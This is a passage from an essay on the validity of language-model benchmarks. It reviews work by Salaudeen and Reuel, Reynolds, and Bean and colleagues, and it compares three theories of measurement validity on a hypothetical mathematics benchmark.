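In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) begin with the claim that someone wants to make. The claim may be about a construct or about something directly observable, which they call a criterion. Suppose a model answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad correctly. One person concludes that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues think the score supports the first claim reasonably well and the second much more weakly.

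They are right that the second claim needs more evidence, but the first may need more than they suggest. The Olympiad is for secondary-school pupils and its problems don't require linear algebra, so they are wrong to say that the problems often use advanced undergraduate techniques such as this. The quickest way to settle the matter is to give the model the textbook questions, which is possible because the claim concerns a criterion and needs no theory of how the model works.

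Salaudeen and colleagues list five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. Unlike the *Standards*, they don't list response processes separately. Benchmark developers could therefore check all five forms without asking how a model solves the problems, unless they treat that question as part of construct validity.

### When good studies don't add up

Reynolds examines what happens when someone joins several such claims. He calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases projectible if the evidence warrants it, and argues that two warranted inferences don't always make a warranted chain. To connect them, the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period at the end of the first study must match those at the start of the second, but the chain can fail even when they all match.

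He imagines one study in which models with higher benchmark scores write legal memos with fewer errors, and another in which lawyers catch 90% of the errors. As an illustration, a low-scoring model might make 40 errors per 100 memos, mostly invented citations, of which the lawyers catch 38. A high-scoring model might make 10, mostly by leaving out important cases, of which the lawyers catch 7. The lawyers have then caught 45 of 50 errors, or 90%. Applying that rate to each model would predict 4 remaining errors for the first and 1 for the second. In fact 2 and 3 remain, so the finished memos contain more errors when the higher-scoring model writes the drafts.

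Reynolds writes the correct calculation as

$$P(Z \mid B)=\sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B)$$

where *B* is the benchmark score, *D* is the state of the draft and *Z* is the state of the memo after review. The second study gives the probability of *Z* for each kind of draft. The formula needs that probability for each kind of draft and each benchmark score, because lawyers may be better at catching one model's errors than another's.

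He therefore asks developers to keep, and where possible share, their results for each item and the exact version of the model, the prompts and the scoring rules. Averages can hide changes in the scores on individual items. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual items changed by nearly seven points on average. A law firm that wants to use the model has to supply the rest of the evidence by sampling its own cases and counting the errors that remain after its lawyers' review.

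Reynolds points out that if the firm does this, its study replaces the inference from the benchmark instead of confirming it. The firm can decide whether to use the product without settling whether the model can reason about law. He also thinks settling that question wouldn't be enough, because a model that reasons well may still work badly with a particular database or a hurried reviewer.

Evaluators can therefore still carry out Reynolds's audit when the response process is unknown, but the audit is harder. He asks them to list the differences that could defeat each inference, and to use evidence about processes to do so. In the illustration, the firm needed to know that the better model tends to omit cases. Evaluators who don't know how a model reaches its answers can't be sure that their list includes the difference that matters.

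### What benchmark makers do

Bean and colleagues show how far current practice is from any of these proposals. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models and found 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Most articles had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

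Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from easily obtained data. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. An exact-match score contains no information about how the model reached its answer. About a third of the articles (35.2%) compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena, the minimum a network account would require.

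Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative items, report the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. In their advice on contamination, they also write that, for many phenomena, the process behind an answer matters as much as whether the answer is correct. But none of the eight recommendations is to identify that process.

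Several of them would still produce evidence about it. For example, Bean and colleagues suggest rewording questions, since models are sensitive to small changes in wording. They also note that problems from an exam without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model that does well on them may not do well with larger numbers. Error analysis can show whether models fail because of the arithmetic, the reading or the answer format. It is less useful for detecting memorization and shortcuts, which tend to produce right answers.

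They apply their recommendations to GSM8K and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about extending this to "logical reasoning". A follower of Kane could easily accept both, because the two judgements concern different interpretations of the same score. A causal theorist would ask whether "performance on grade-school mathematics questions" names an attribute that causes the score or is just another name for the score.

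### One mathematics benchmark under three theories

Suppose researchers have tested 40 models on a new mathematics benchmark and on several older mathematics tests, and the scores correlate at 0.90. A new model then scores 92% on the new benchmark. The questions are a fair sample of their kind, and checks have found no contamination, but nobody knows how the models solve the problems.

| Claim | Causal theory | Network account | Argument-based approach |
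|---|---|---|---|
| The model would get about 92% of similar questions right | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | Yes |
| It will probably do well on the older tests | Yes, as a prediction | Yes | Yes, if it resembles the 40 models |
| The benchmark measures mathematical reasoning | Only as a hypothesis | Yes, relative to a network, if the other predicted correlations also hold | Not without a theory of reasoning and evidence for it |
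| The model reasons its way to its answers | Not yet | Not from correlations alone | Not yet |

The three theories agree about the predictions. If scores on one of the older tests have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.90 lets the researchers predict a model's score with a typical error of

$$10\sqrt{1-0.90^2} \approx 4.4$$

points. A school that wants a model to answer questions like those on the older test may need nothing more. The causal theorist would only add that a good prediction isn't a measurement.

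They disagree about the third claim. The causal theorist can say that something probably makes some models better than others at all these tests, and that it may be reasoning, size or practice on similar problems, but she doesn't yet know whether the benchmark is valid for reasoning. Freiesleben would also want more than the correlation with other mathematics tests, since the correlation may only show that all of them are mathematics tests. But if the scores were also related as expected to working memory and emotional intelligence, he would let the researchers say that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to their network. A follower of Kane would ask what the researchers want to do with the claim, and might advise them to leave it out if they only need the prediction.

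Suppose the researchers discover that all the models recognize familiar types of problem and fill in a standard solution, and that they fail when a problem fits no type. The 92% and the correlation stay the same, and the prediction for similar questions still holds. Anyone using the argument-based approach has to limit the conclusion to familiar types of problem. The causal theorist can drop the hypothesis that differences in reasoning produced the scores, assuming that reasoning means more than matching problems to types. Researchers who said the benchmark measures reasoning relative to their network have a harder choice, because every correlation in the network may still hold. They can add a prediction about unfamiliar problems, which the models will fail, or they can keep the network and accept that "reasoning", as they use the word, includes filling in standard solutions.
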